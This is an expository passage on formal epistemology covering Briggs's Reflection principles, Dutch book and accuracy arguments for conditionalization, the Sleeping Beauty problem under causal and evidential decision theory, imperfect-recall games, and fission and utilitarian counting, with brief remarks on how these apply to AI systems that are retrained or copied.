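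The first condition requires her to be certain that she will keep treating each piece of evidence as she does now, at least as it bears on A, and the second that whatever she learns will be true. Briggs also assumes that she knows her own credences perfectly and can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update. The principle then follows from the laws of probability. Her later credence in A will be r only if she learns a proposition conditional on which her present credence in A is already r. Her present credence in A, given that her later credence will be r, is an average of those conditional credences, so it is also r.

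Perfect self-knowledge is a strong assumption. Bronfman recommends assuming self-trust instead, because the intuitive case for Reflection has nothing to do with perfect access to one's own beliefs.

Qualified Reflection doesn't apply to the drug LSQ. If the drug damages the agent's reasoning, she fails the first condition, and if it gives her false evidence, she fails the second. An agent who forgets the spaghetti also fails the first condition. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, instead deals with forgetting by adding a second, backward-looking principle.

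The principle does apply to a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has made a great discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position rightly come to doubt theirs within three months. Suppose she expects to get true evidence that isn't misleading, and to respond to it properly. Then her credence in the discovery now, on the supposition that she will end up with a credence of 0.01, should be 0.01. Some philosophers object that expecting evidence against a hypothesis is different from having it. Briggs accepts the result anyway, which seems right, because learning that you will get good evidence against a hypothesis is already evidence against it.

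Hardly anyone is *certain* of reasoning well in future, so Qualified Reflection by itself is of little use. Briggs therefore gives a second principle, Distorted Reflection, for agents with doubts:

P₀(A given P₁(A) = r) = r − D_r

D_r = Σ [r − P₀(A given W)] × P₀(W) / P₀(P₁(A) = r)

Each W is a case in which the agent gets some particular evidence B and ends up with credence r in A. P₀(A given W) is the credence in A that she now thinks would be appropriate if W happened, so the term in square brackets is how overconfident she would be. She multiplies this by the probability of W, adds up the results for every W, and divides by the probability that her later credence will be r. D_r is the overconfidence she should expect given that she ends up with credence r. It is negative if she expects to be underconfident.

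Suppose your friend Persi, a magician, is going to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he will know, and otherwise he will guess. He is so persuasive that if he says heads, you will become certain of heads. There is a 50% chance that he will say heads. Your present credence in heads, on the supposition that you will become certain of it, should be only 0.95, because there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he has guessed correctly. So D₁ = (1 − 0.95) × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.05.

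Now suppose that Persi talks faster when he is guessing, but you will believe him either way. There is a 5% chance that he will quickly say heads, which would justify a credence of 0.5 in heads, and a 45% chance that he will slowly say heads, which would justify certainty. D₁ is [(1 − 0.5) × 0.05 + (1 − 1) × 0.45] / 0.5, which is again 0.05. The correction is the same whether you expect to be slightly wrong every time or very wrong occasionally.

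With LSQ, the agent's later confidence is irrelevant to whether she can fly. Her current credence is 0.01 whatever that confidence turns out to be, so D is 0.98 and the formula leaves her at 0.01. Distorted Reflection can't fail, because it follows from the probability axioms. For the same reason, the agent must supply the estimates of her own errors, so the formula won't help if she has no idea how her judgment might fail. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which is also useful because it breaks a hard calculation into easier ones.

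In Briggs's own counterexample to Reflection, an agnostic is thinking of doing a PhD at William James University, where all the professors think that one may choose what to believe, and she expects to come out a theist. Whether she should already become more confident that God exists depends on why her belief would change. If the university would teach her to notice evidence that she had been missing, she should defer to her later self. If it would ruin her standards, she should ignore the change. If she expects a bit of both, she should make a partial correction, as with Persi.

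Applying these principles to an AI system that foresees its own retraining is an inference, and related work on AI addresses different questions. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an idealized reasoner that learns to match its present expectations to its expected future ones, but this reasoner changes its mind by observing deductions and thinking for longer. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) propose a version of Reflection for values, under which an agent, which may be artificial, should value an act now at the average value it expects to assign after further thought. They restrict this to cases where the agent makes its existing commitments more precise. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider AI systems that can modify themselves, but they define a system as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later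 self. A system could meet that definition without treating its later beliefs as evidence about the world.

### Incoherence and self-doubt

To explain what is wrong with the Dutch book for Reflection, Briggs argues that some Dutch books expose incoherence and others expose only self-doubt. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent, because the two beliefs can't both be true. Someone who believes that she *has* contradictory beliefs is merely self-doubting. That belief could be true, and she may have excellent evidence for it.

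To tell them apart, Briggs holds fixed the bets the agent actually makes and asks how they would turn out in other possible worlds, including worlds where she has different beliefs. If the bets lose in all of them, she is incoherent. If nobody slipped our agent the drug, she has made only the first two bets and has lost 49 cents. But if her credence had risen and she couldn't fly, those same bets would have made her 50 cents, with a cent for the ticket and 49 cents on the even bet, so this Dutch book exposes only self-doubt. For the conditionalization Dutch book, Briggs borrows David Lewis's assumption that the agent can't be mistaken about what she has learned, and considers only worlds in which her actual evidence is true. The bets lose in all of those worlds, so failing to conditionalize is incoherent.

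Anna Mahtani objects that the test counts too many people as incoherent. In *Diachronic Dutch Books*, an early version of her article, she adds one detail to the spaghetti case. You suspect, but aren't certain, that you will forget your dinner, and you will know later whether your credence has fallen to 0.1. That knowledge is now part of your evidence, so Briggs's test considers only worlds in which it is true. The bets lose in all of them, so you count as incoherent. But you have only suspected a future lapse and then found out what you believe, and it is hard to see how finding that out could make you incoherent.

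Briggs replied in correspondence that coherence requires being certain that one will conditionalize, so a person who conditionalizes without that certainty is incoherent: "It's not good enough to end up having conditionalized by sheer luck." Mahtani answers with the example of a spectator at a chess match. A master tells her that one player can force checkmate in two moves. She works out which player it is, quickly and correctly, but isn't quite sure that she reasoned well. It would be harsh to call her incoherent for that. By replying this way, Briggs also gives up much of the point of distinguishing self-doubt from incoherence, since self-doubt was supposed to be compatible with coherence.

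In *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012), Mahtani concludes that we should reject all Dutch book arguments that use bets made at different times, including the one for conditionalization. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2015), she proposes a different test, which counts an agent as incoherent only if the bets the agent would accept lose however one interprets the sentences in them. The Dutch book for Reflection fails this test, and Mahtani leaves open whether there is one for conditionalization that passes. Pust, in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, replies that the new test doesn't support some highly plausible requirements of coherence. It would help to have an argument for conditionalization that doesn't involve betting.

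### Scoring a prior together with a plan

In *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018), Briggs and Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, assume that beliefs aim at the truth and score them by how far they are from it. They score an agent's *prior* and her plan together. The prior is her set of credences before the evidence arrives, and the plan specifies the credences to adopt on learning each thing she might learn.

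The score measures inaccuracy, so lower is better. Pettigrew and Briggs assume that an agent's inaccuracy is the sum of the inaccuracies of her individual credences, that each of these depends only on the credence and whether the proposition is true, and that it changes without jumps as the credence changes. They also assume *strict propriety*: anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects those credences to be less inaccurate than any others. The Brier score, which squares the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), meets all these conditions. The plain gap is not strictly proper, because someone 70% confident of rain would expect a gap of 0.42 if she kept her credence at 0.7 but only 0.3 if she raised it to 1, so she would expect to do better by exaggerating. The inaccuracy of a pair is the inaccuracy of the prior plus that of whichever planned credences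 the agent would adopt. The two parts can have different weights, as long as both are positive.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 1/3 in each of three possible worlds and will learn whether world 3 is actual. If she learns that it isn't, she plans to have a credence of 0.8 in world 1 and 0.2 in world 2, though conditionalization would require 0.5 in each. In world 1, her prior credences are off by 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which gives a Brier score of 0.667. Her planned credences are off by 0.2 and 0.2, which adds 0.08. In world 3, she becomes certain of the truth, so the plan adds nothing.

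| Prior in worlds 1, 2 and 3 | Plan for worlds 1 and 2 | Total in world 1 | Total in world 2 | Total in world 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.747 | 1.947 | 0.667 |
| 0.41, 0.21, 0.38 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.717 | 1.917 | 0.597 |
| 0.42, 0.21, 0.37 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.740 | 1.826 | 0.617 |

The second pair is more accurate than the first in every world, but it doesn't quite satisfy conditionalization either, because 0.41/0.62 is about 0.66, not 0.7. The third pair does, and it is also more accurate than the first in every world.

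Pettigrew and Briggs prove that this always happens. If a pair doesn't conditionalize, another pair that conditionalizes and obeys the laws of probability is more accurate in every world. If a pair breaks the laws of probability, some pair that obeys them and conditionalizes is at least as accurate in every world and more accurate in some. They also claim that no pair can improve in this way on one that already obeys the laws and conditionalizes.

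The proof is geometrical. The prior and the planned credences form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Each world has a target, formed by replacing the prior and the credences planned for that world with the truth, and leaving the other planned credences unchanged. The pair's inaccuracy in a world is its distance from that world's target. If the prior obeys the laws of probability, the pair conditionalizes exactly when it is the average of its own targets, weighted by the prior credences. In the example, averaging the three targets with weights of 1/3 gives planned credences of 0.6 and 0.4. The first pair has 0.8 and 0.2 instead, so it lies outside the region that the targets enclose. For any point outside such a region, some point inside is closer to every target.

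With the Brier score, moving to the nearest point takes the first pair almost exactly to the second, giving a prior of about 0.41, 0.22 and 0.37 and a plan of about 0.71 and 0.29. The result may still not conditionalize, because changing the plan also moves the target for world 3. Pettigrew and Briggs complete the proof by showing that a sequence of better and better pairs must end, and that it can end only at a pair that conditionalizes.

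Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave an earlier argument in *Justifying Conditionalization* (2006). They proved that conditionalization is the only updating rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility (here, expected accuracy). Given a prior of 1/3 for each world, the 0.8 and 0.2 plan has an expected Brier score of (0.08 + 1.28 + 0)/3, or 0.453, while conditionalizing has one of (0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.333, so the agent should expect to do better by conditionalizing. But if world 1 is the actual one, her own plan scores much better, at 0.08 rather than 0.5. Pettigrew and Briggs say this makes her plan a bad bet, like a lottery ticket, and buying one isn't inconsistent. Their own argument doesn't rely on expected utility, which Buchak and others reject. It needs only the much less controversial idea that one shouldn't choose an option that is worse than another whatever happens.

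The two arguments also differ in what the agent must change. Greaves and Wallace take the prior as given and criticize the plan. Pettigrew and Briggs's theorem is an objection only to the combination of prior and plan, so an agent could keep the 0.8 and 0.2 plan by switching to a prior of 8/15, 2/15 and 1/3.

### What the theorem leaves open

Nielsen (2021) showed in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization* that the theorem's last claim is false as stated. Suppose the agent has credence 0 in world 1 and 1/2 in each of the others, and plans to become certain of world 2 if she learns that world 1 is actual. This plan is unreasonable, but it counts as conditionalizing because the definition doesn't constrain how she responds to evidence to which she gave no credence. If she planned to become certain of world 1 instead, she would be more accurate in world 1 and equally accurate in the others.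 Nielsen repairs the argument by requiring the agent to plan to be certain of whatever she learns. No pair beats one that meets this requirement, conditionalizes and obeys the laws of probability, so the argument still supports planning to conditionalize.

Whether the agent must carry out the plan is a harder question. Suppose you buy cinema tickets on Saturday morning, then change your mind and sell them to a friend that afternoon for slightly less. You would certainly have had more money if you had done neither, but it wasn't irrational to change your mind. Pettigrew and Briggs accept that the same is true of beliefs. They think their argument shows that earlier and later credences ought to fit together, but not that an agent must stick to the prior it starts with. A sceptic can reject even the weaker conclusion by denying that accuracy over a whole lifetime matters, and Pettigrew and Briggs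 say they aren't sure how to settle that dispute.

The proofs also require a finite number of propositions, so they don't cover an agent with a credence about every possible bias of a coin. And they require that the things the agent might learn not overlap, but they do overlap when you glance at a distant clock. If the hour hand points to 3, you may learn only that it is between 2 and 4, and if it points to 4, only that it is between 3 and 5. Nielsen makes the same assumption for convenience but calls it "not really philosophically defensible".

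Evidence can also be false, and there has been more progress on this problem. Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, credits Michael Rescorla with noticing that the standard arguments for conditionalization assume that whatever the agent becomes certain of is true. Pettigrew avoids this assumption by using a form of Reflection that builds on van Fraassen (1995), who had by then stopped relying on Dutch books. It requires the agent's present credences, taken together, to be a weighted average of the sets of credences she might have later. Pettigrew proves that if they aren't, some other combination of present and later credences is more accurate in every world, even if she has become certain of something false. If she will become certain of exactly one of several mutually exclusive propositions, the principle also implies that she should conditionalize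 on that proposition, provided she gave it positive credence beforehand.

The flying drug is no problem for this version. If an agent doubts now that she can fly but is bound to believe it later, her credences don't fit together, and Pettigrew can say the later ones are at fault. He is more worried by a milder case, in which the same evidence permits two different sets of credences. A woman always holds the more extreme set in the evening, when she is stressed, and the more moderate one after a night's sleep, though she learns nothing overnight. Each set is reasonable, but together they violate the principle, and Pettigrew can't decide whether she is irrational. The cinema example suggests that she isn't, since she has only changed her mind, but unlike in that example, she knew beforehand that she would.

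## Beliefs and values for agents that can be copied

Beliefs about who, where or when one is are called *self-locating*, and conditionalization can't handle even the simplest of them. At noon, someone who can see a clock gives no credence to the claim that it is now 12:01. A minute later she is certain of it, but conditionalization doesn't tell her how to respond to something she had ruled out. The problem is harder if she might also have lived through this moment before.

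### The Sleeping Beauty problem

Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, gave the standard example. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

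Elga's answer is 1/3. If the coin landed tails, Beauty has no reason to think it is Monday rather than Tuesday, so she should give those two possibilities equal credence. If she learned that it was Monday, she should be 50% confident of heads, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, and a fair coin not yet tossed has a 50% chance of landing heads. So she should also give equal credence to Monday with heads and Monday with tails, which means all three possibilities get 1/3.

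David Lewis answered 1/2. He reasoned that Beauty was 50% confident in heads on Sunday and already knew she would wake up whatever happened, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Philosophers call the two camps *thirders* and *halfers*.

Lewis also thought that Beauty should become 2/3 confident of heads when she learns that it is Monday. That makes her easy to exploit. On Sunday, a bookmaker charges her 1/2 for a ticket that pays 1 on tails. On Monday, after telling her the day, he charges her 2/3 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads. She has spent 7/6 and will get back 1 however the coin lands.

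Briggs's *Putting a Value on Beauty* appeared in 2010 and began as a chapter of Briggs's *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (2009). It turns the two answers into general rules. Briggs divides an agent's opinions into her credences about what the world is like, which she updates by conditionalization, and a count of how many places in each possible world she might now occupy. The Halfer Rule ignores the count. The Thirder Rule multiplies by it:

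credence in W = P(W) × N(W) / Σ P(V) × N(V)

Here P(W) is her credence in world W before she takes account of her location, N(W) is the number of places in W where she might be, and the sum covers every world V that she hasn't ruled out. For Beauty, heads gets ½ × 1 and tails gets ½ × 2, so her credence in heads is 1/3. Once she learns that it is Monday, there is only one place she might be in each world, and both rules give 1/2, so Briggs's halfer avoids the problem that Lewis's halfer faces.

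### What Beauty should pay for a bet

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, a bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. On Sunday she can work out a fair price without deciding what she will believe when she wakes. If she always buys at price x, she gains 1 − x on heads and loses 2x on tails, because she wakes twice and buys two worthless tickets. Her expected gain is ½(1 − x) − ½(2x), which is zero when x = 1/3, so the fair price is 1/3.

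How much she will pay depends on her decision theory as well as her credence. Under CDT, she considers only the ticket in front of her, since buying it won't cause her to buy another on the other day, so she pays up to her credence in heads. Under EDT, buying now is evidence that she also buys at the other waking, if there is one, because she has the same beliefs and desires both times and decides the same way. With credence p in heads, she expects to gain p(1 − x) − (1 − p)2x by buying at price x, so she pays up to p/(2 − p).

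| Credence in heads | Highest price under CDT | Highest price under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Two of the four combinations give the price that looked fair on Sunday. Briggs shows that the other two, halfers who follow CDT and thirders who follow EDT, are open to Dutch books. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised the Dutch book against the first, and Briggs devised the one against the second.

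| | CDT halfer, heads | CDT halfer, tails | EDT thirder, heads | EDT thirder, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −15 | +15 | +15 | −15 |
| Monday's bet | +10 | −10 | −20 | +5 |
| Tuesday's bet | none | −10 | none | +5 |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Beauty considers each bet fair when the bookmaker offers it, so a tiny bonus would make her want it. For instance, when the EDT thirder wakes, she thinks she has a 1/3 chance of losing 20 and a 2/3 chance of winning 5 twice, so her expected gain is zero.

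A Dutch book does not show that an agent is irrational if it relies on deception. A bookmaker who already knows tomorrow's weather can make anyone lose money by selling only losing bets. Briggs uses this point to reject a Dutch book against thirders by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. In it, Beauty accepts a bet on Sunday that wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails, then one on Monday that loses 20 on heads and wins 10 on tails. She loses 5 either way, but only if the bookmaker does not offer the second bet again on Tuesday. If she knew that he came only on Monday, she could infer the day from his arrival and would refuse the second bet. Hitchcock's bookmaker avoids this problem by going to sleep when Beauty does and having his own memory wiped.

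Briggs gives a proof in the same chapter that the two remaining combinations are safe. An agent who uses either one accepts exactly the bets that would look good on Sunday if she counted the payoff once for every waking. Her repeated small bets therefore correspond to single larger bets by an ordinary agent who wakes only once. Briggs then appeals to Paul Teller's theorem that nobody can make a Dutch book against an ordinary agent who has coherent credences and conditionalizes.

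### The argument from accuracy

Briggs reaches the same pairing without bets, by asking which credence would make Beauty's beliefs least inaccurate. If her credence in heads is q, her Brier score at each waking is (1 − q)² when the coin landed heads and q² when it landed tails. She wakes twice on tails, so if we add up the inaccuracy of all her wakings, the expected total is ½(1 − q)² + ½(2q²), which is lowest at q = 1/3. If we instead average over the wakings in each world, the expected inaccuracy is ½(1 − q)² + ½q², which is lowest at q = 1/2.

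Briggs argues that followers of CDT should use the total. Being wrong on Monday doesn't cause Beauty to be wrong on Tuesday, so each waking should count the same, and averaging would make each mistake count for less in a world with more wakings. Under EDT, being wrong at one waking is conclusive evidence of being wrong at the other. Adding up the errors would count a single mistake twice, so followers of EDT should use the average.

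This argument is less convincing than the one from bets. Money lost on two mornings adds up, even under EDT. If Beauty cares about accuracy in the same way, she could follow EDT and still think two inaccurate mornings are worse than one.

It may also seem bizarre for a theory of choice to determine how confident someone should be about a coin toss. Briggs admits to mixing practical with epistemic rationality but claims to be "in good company", since nearly every argument that credences should obey the laws of probability does the same. That is a fair answer to people who accept such arguments. Anna Mahtani rejects all Dutch books with bets made at different times, so she has to reject the ones Briggs uses too.

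### Pieces of coloured paper

Briggs thinks one consideration favours the Thirder Rule whatever one's decision theory. In a variant by Michael Titelbaum, a friend leaves a red piece of paper in Beauty's room on one day and a blue one on the other, and decides the order by rolling a die, independently of the coin. On Sunday, the four combinations of coin result and colour order are equally likely. When Beauty wakes and sees red, she can rule out heads with blue on Monday. Only one of the three remaining combinations has heads, so the Halfer Rule now gives heads a probability of 1/3. It would also have given 1/3 if she had seen blue.

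So an irrelevant piece of paper is enough to change a halfer's credence in heads to 1/3. She can get nearly the same result without a friend's help by tossing a coin ten times whenever she wakes. Two such sequences match only about once in 1,000 times, so her credence in heads will drop to nearly 1/3. The Thirder Rule gives 1/3 with or without the paper. Briggs concludes that this is a reason to prefer CDT, which goes with the Thirder Rule, but perhaps a weak one because people are rarely in Beauty's position.

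A halfer can avoid the result with a different rule. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes a version of halfing in which Beauty treats her current waking as a random draw from all the wakings in the actual world. Seeing red is then certain if the coin landed heads and red came first, but 50% likely if it landed tails. Her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

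This won't protect her in Conitzer's own case, where researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coins land. One coin makes Monday's room white or black, and a second makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. If she wakes in a white room, three possibilities remain: it is Monday and tomorrow's room will be grey, it is Monday and tomorrow's will be black, or it is Tuesday and yesterday's was black. Halfers and thirders agree that these are equally likely, because each of the three worlds contains exactly one white waking. Her credence that the second coin landed "opposite" should therefore be 2/3.

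Before the experiment, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Then, each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another ticket for 24 that pays 33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

| | Second coin lands "grey" | Second coin lands "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket | +22 | −20 |
| Later tickets | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

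Under CDT, the later ticket has an expected value of 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, so she refuses it. Under EDT, buying in the white room is strong evidence that she also buys in the black room, because the colour gives her no reason to choose differently. The ticket's expected value is then 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she buys it and is sure to lose 2 overall.

This doesn't contradict Briggs's proof because, as Conitzer points out, the proof implicitly assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. A thirder who follows CDT would say that two mistakes cancel under that assumption: EDT counts the effect of a choice once for every similar waking, and the Halfer Rule fails to give extra credence to worlds that contain more such wakings. In the white room, only the first mistake remains, since Beauty can tell white from black.

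Beauty could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in the white room is evidence about her choice in the black one. But when we see someone be kind to a person on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. And Conitzer can stipulate that a brain examination has shown Beauty that colours don't affect her decisions. Even without amnesia, two people who think alike and share a bank account can lose 2 between them in the same way, though Conitzer is less sure that this makes them irrational.

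Followers of EDT can still take one box in Newcomb's problem, because it doesn't involve a second, similar choice. But Briggs's advice that they be halfers is no longer guaranteed to protect them from Dutch books. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) reaches the same conclusion about that advice, and credits Briggs with the Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT.

### Recent arguments for each answer

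Zhang (2026) still defends the remedy. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* works through both of Briggs's Dutch books, accepts the pairing and recommends EDT with credence 1/2. Zhang objects that CDT suits choices whose important circumstances lie in the past, whereas on Monday Beauty's other choice is still to come. But CDT evaluates a choice by its effects, and because of the drug, Monday's choice doesn't cause Tuesday's.

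Zhang also points out that Beauty could refuse to take part in the experiment, but avoiding bookmakers wouldn't cure the fault in her opinions that a Dutch book is meant to expose. A third objection is that a halfer who follows CDT would lose even more if tails meant 100 wakings. This is an objection to combining CDT with halfing, since a thirder's credence in heads would be 1/101 and she would turn the bet down.

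Zhang says that the coloured paper leaves Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2, because she sees both red and blue if the coin lands tails, so the two aren't exclusive. Yet Zhang agrees that her credence should be 1/3 given red and 1/3 given blue, and she is always looking at one or the other. Zhang cites Conitzer's paper but doesn't answer its Dutch book argument.

Lennart Ackermans argues for 1/3 without appealing to bets. *Sleeping Beauty* (2024) gives Beauty a lucid dream on each day, and *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (2026) uses dreams to argue against Lewis's version of halfing from its own principles. While dreaming, Beauty should have credence 1/2 in heads. When the researchers then wake her, she learns that today is a day when they wake her, so her credence should fall.

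Suppose that while dreaming, Beauty considers Monday and Tuesday equally likely, however the coin landed. The chance that the experimenters will wake her today is then 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails, so her credence in heads after waking is ¼ / (¼ + ½) = 1/3. A halfer who wants to resist this argument has to explain why a Beauty who dreams should have a different credence from one who sleeps soundly. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, replies to Joel Pust about double-halfers, who keep their credence in heads at 1/2 even after learning that it is Monday, as Briggs's rule requires.

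If Ackermans is right, followers of EDT can't adopt a credence of 1/2 just because it would protect them from Hitchcock's bookmaker. They must have a credence of 1/3 like everyone else, and Briggs's second Dutch book then becomes an argument against EDT itself.

### Copies and players who forget

Briggs's chapter is about a person in a strange experiment, not AI. But a program can start each session with no memory of the last, so Beauty's position needn't be rare for software. Different sessions and copies usually receive different inputs, though, which makes them more like Beauty in the white and black rooms than like the original Beauty. Conitzer's result is therefore more relevant to them than Briggs's proof.

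Game theorists have studied the problem in a form that covers both people and programs. In a game with *imperfect recall*, a player forgets something they once knew. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) compares the strategy that looks best at the outset with two kinds of equilibrium, which are strategies that a player has no reason to abandon partway through. One combines CDT with a general form of thirding, and the other combines EDT with a general form of double halving, the same pairings as Briggs's. Under CDT, the player considers changing only the present action and assumes they will stick to the old strategy elsewhere, while under EDT they consider changing what they do at every point they can't tell apart from this one.

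The difference can favour EDT. Suppose researchers wake Beauty twice for certain and pay her 10 if she presses a button both times, but fine her 1 if she presses it only once. Under CDT, if she expects not to press it at the other waking, she should not press it now, so she gets nothing. Under EDT, she presses it both times and gets 10. The 2023 paper proves that the CDT equilibria are exactly the points that satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a standard mathematical test for an optimum. A strategy can meet these conditions when small changes wouldn't improve it, even though a large change would. But finding an EDT equilibrium is NP-hard, so probably no method can do it efficiently in every game.

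*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the analysis to several players and proves that every such game has a CDT equilibrium. It draws little on Briggs, citing *Putting a Value on Beauty* as one of several works that examine which combinations of decision theory and belief avoid Dutch books. Its own subject is how hard the equilibria are to compute.

Armstrong (2011) proposes leaving out the credence. In his *anthropic decision theory*, an agent identifies the decisions that are linked to her own, then chooses as though she controlled all of them, using the ordinary 50% chance of heads. The theory covers both identical and non-identical agents. Linked agents who are each considering buying the heads ticket should pay up to 1/3 if they want to maximize their total winnings, and up to 1/2 if they care about the average winnings per agent. The choice between total and average also divided thirders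 from halfers in Briggs's accuracy argument, but here it depends on what the agents want. Armstrong claims only that following the theory brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory of choice.

### Persons who will divide

To care about a total, we have to decide what to count, and that is hard if people can divide. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* (2015), Briggs and the philosopher Daniel Nolan examine what follows from combining a popular theory of personal identity with the idea that we should add up everyone's welfare.

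The theory is meant to solve a puzzle. Suppose Ann's body divides into two, and each of the resulting people, Beth and Cath, remembers Ann's life and has her character. Beth and Cath are different people, so Ann can't be identical to both, and it would be arbitrary to identify her with just one. On the *multiple occupancy* view, which David Lewis defended, Beth and Cath both existed all along, and "Ann" was a name for both of them. They shared a body until it divided, much as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they fork.

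Suppose a doctor has one dose of a painkiller. It would relieve 10 units of pain in an ordinary patient, or 1 unit in a patient who will one day divide into 20. On the multiple occupancy view, 20 people already share the second patient's body, and each of them would be 1 unit better off. If the doctor simply adds up welfare, she will give the dose to the second patient, for a total benefit of 20 units rather than 10.

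Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, a creature that gets so much more pleasure from everything than we do that a utilitarian would have to give it all we have. The patient who will divide, by contrast, has an ordinary capacity for pleasure and feels no more relief than anyone else would. The patient's claim also depends on the distant future, since it falls to 1 unit if the division never happens.

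Briggs and Nolan find that infinite utility creates further problems. If a body will keep dividing forever, infinitely many people may already share it, and giving them a biscuit does more good than any finite benefit to others. They also derive a new version of Derek Parfit's *repugnant conclusion*, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all live very well. In their version, the large population can begin in a single body. For simplicity, Briggs and Nolan assume that we should always produce the most good, but they argue that other moral theories face similar problems.

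One could keep the theory of identity and count differently. Lewis allowed that we may count the people in an undivided body as one, since they share everything at that time. The doctor would then count one patient in each bed and treat the one in greater pain. But then 20 distinct people get no more weight than one, and someone who thinks each person's welfare matters separately will ask why sharing a body should make the difference. Others will take the result as a reason to reject multiple occupancy, and they then have to say what happened to Ann.
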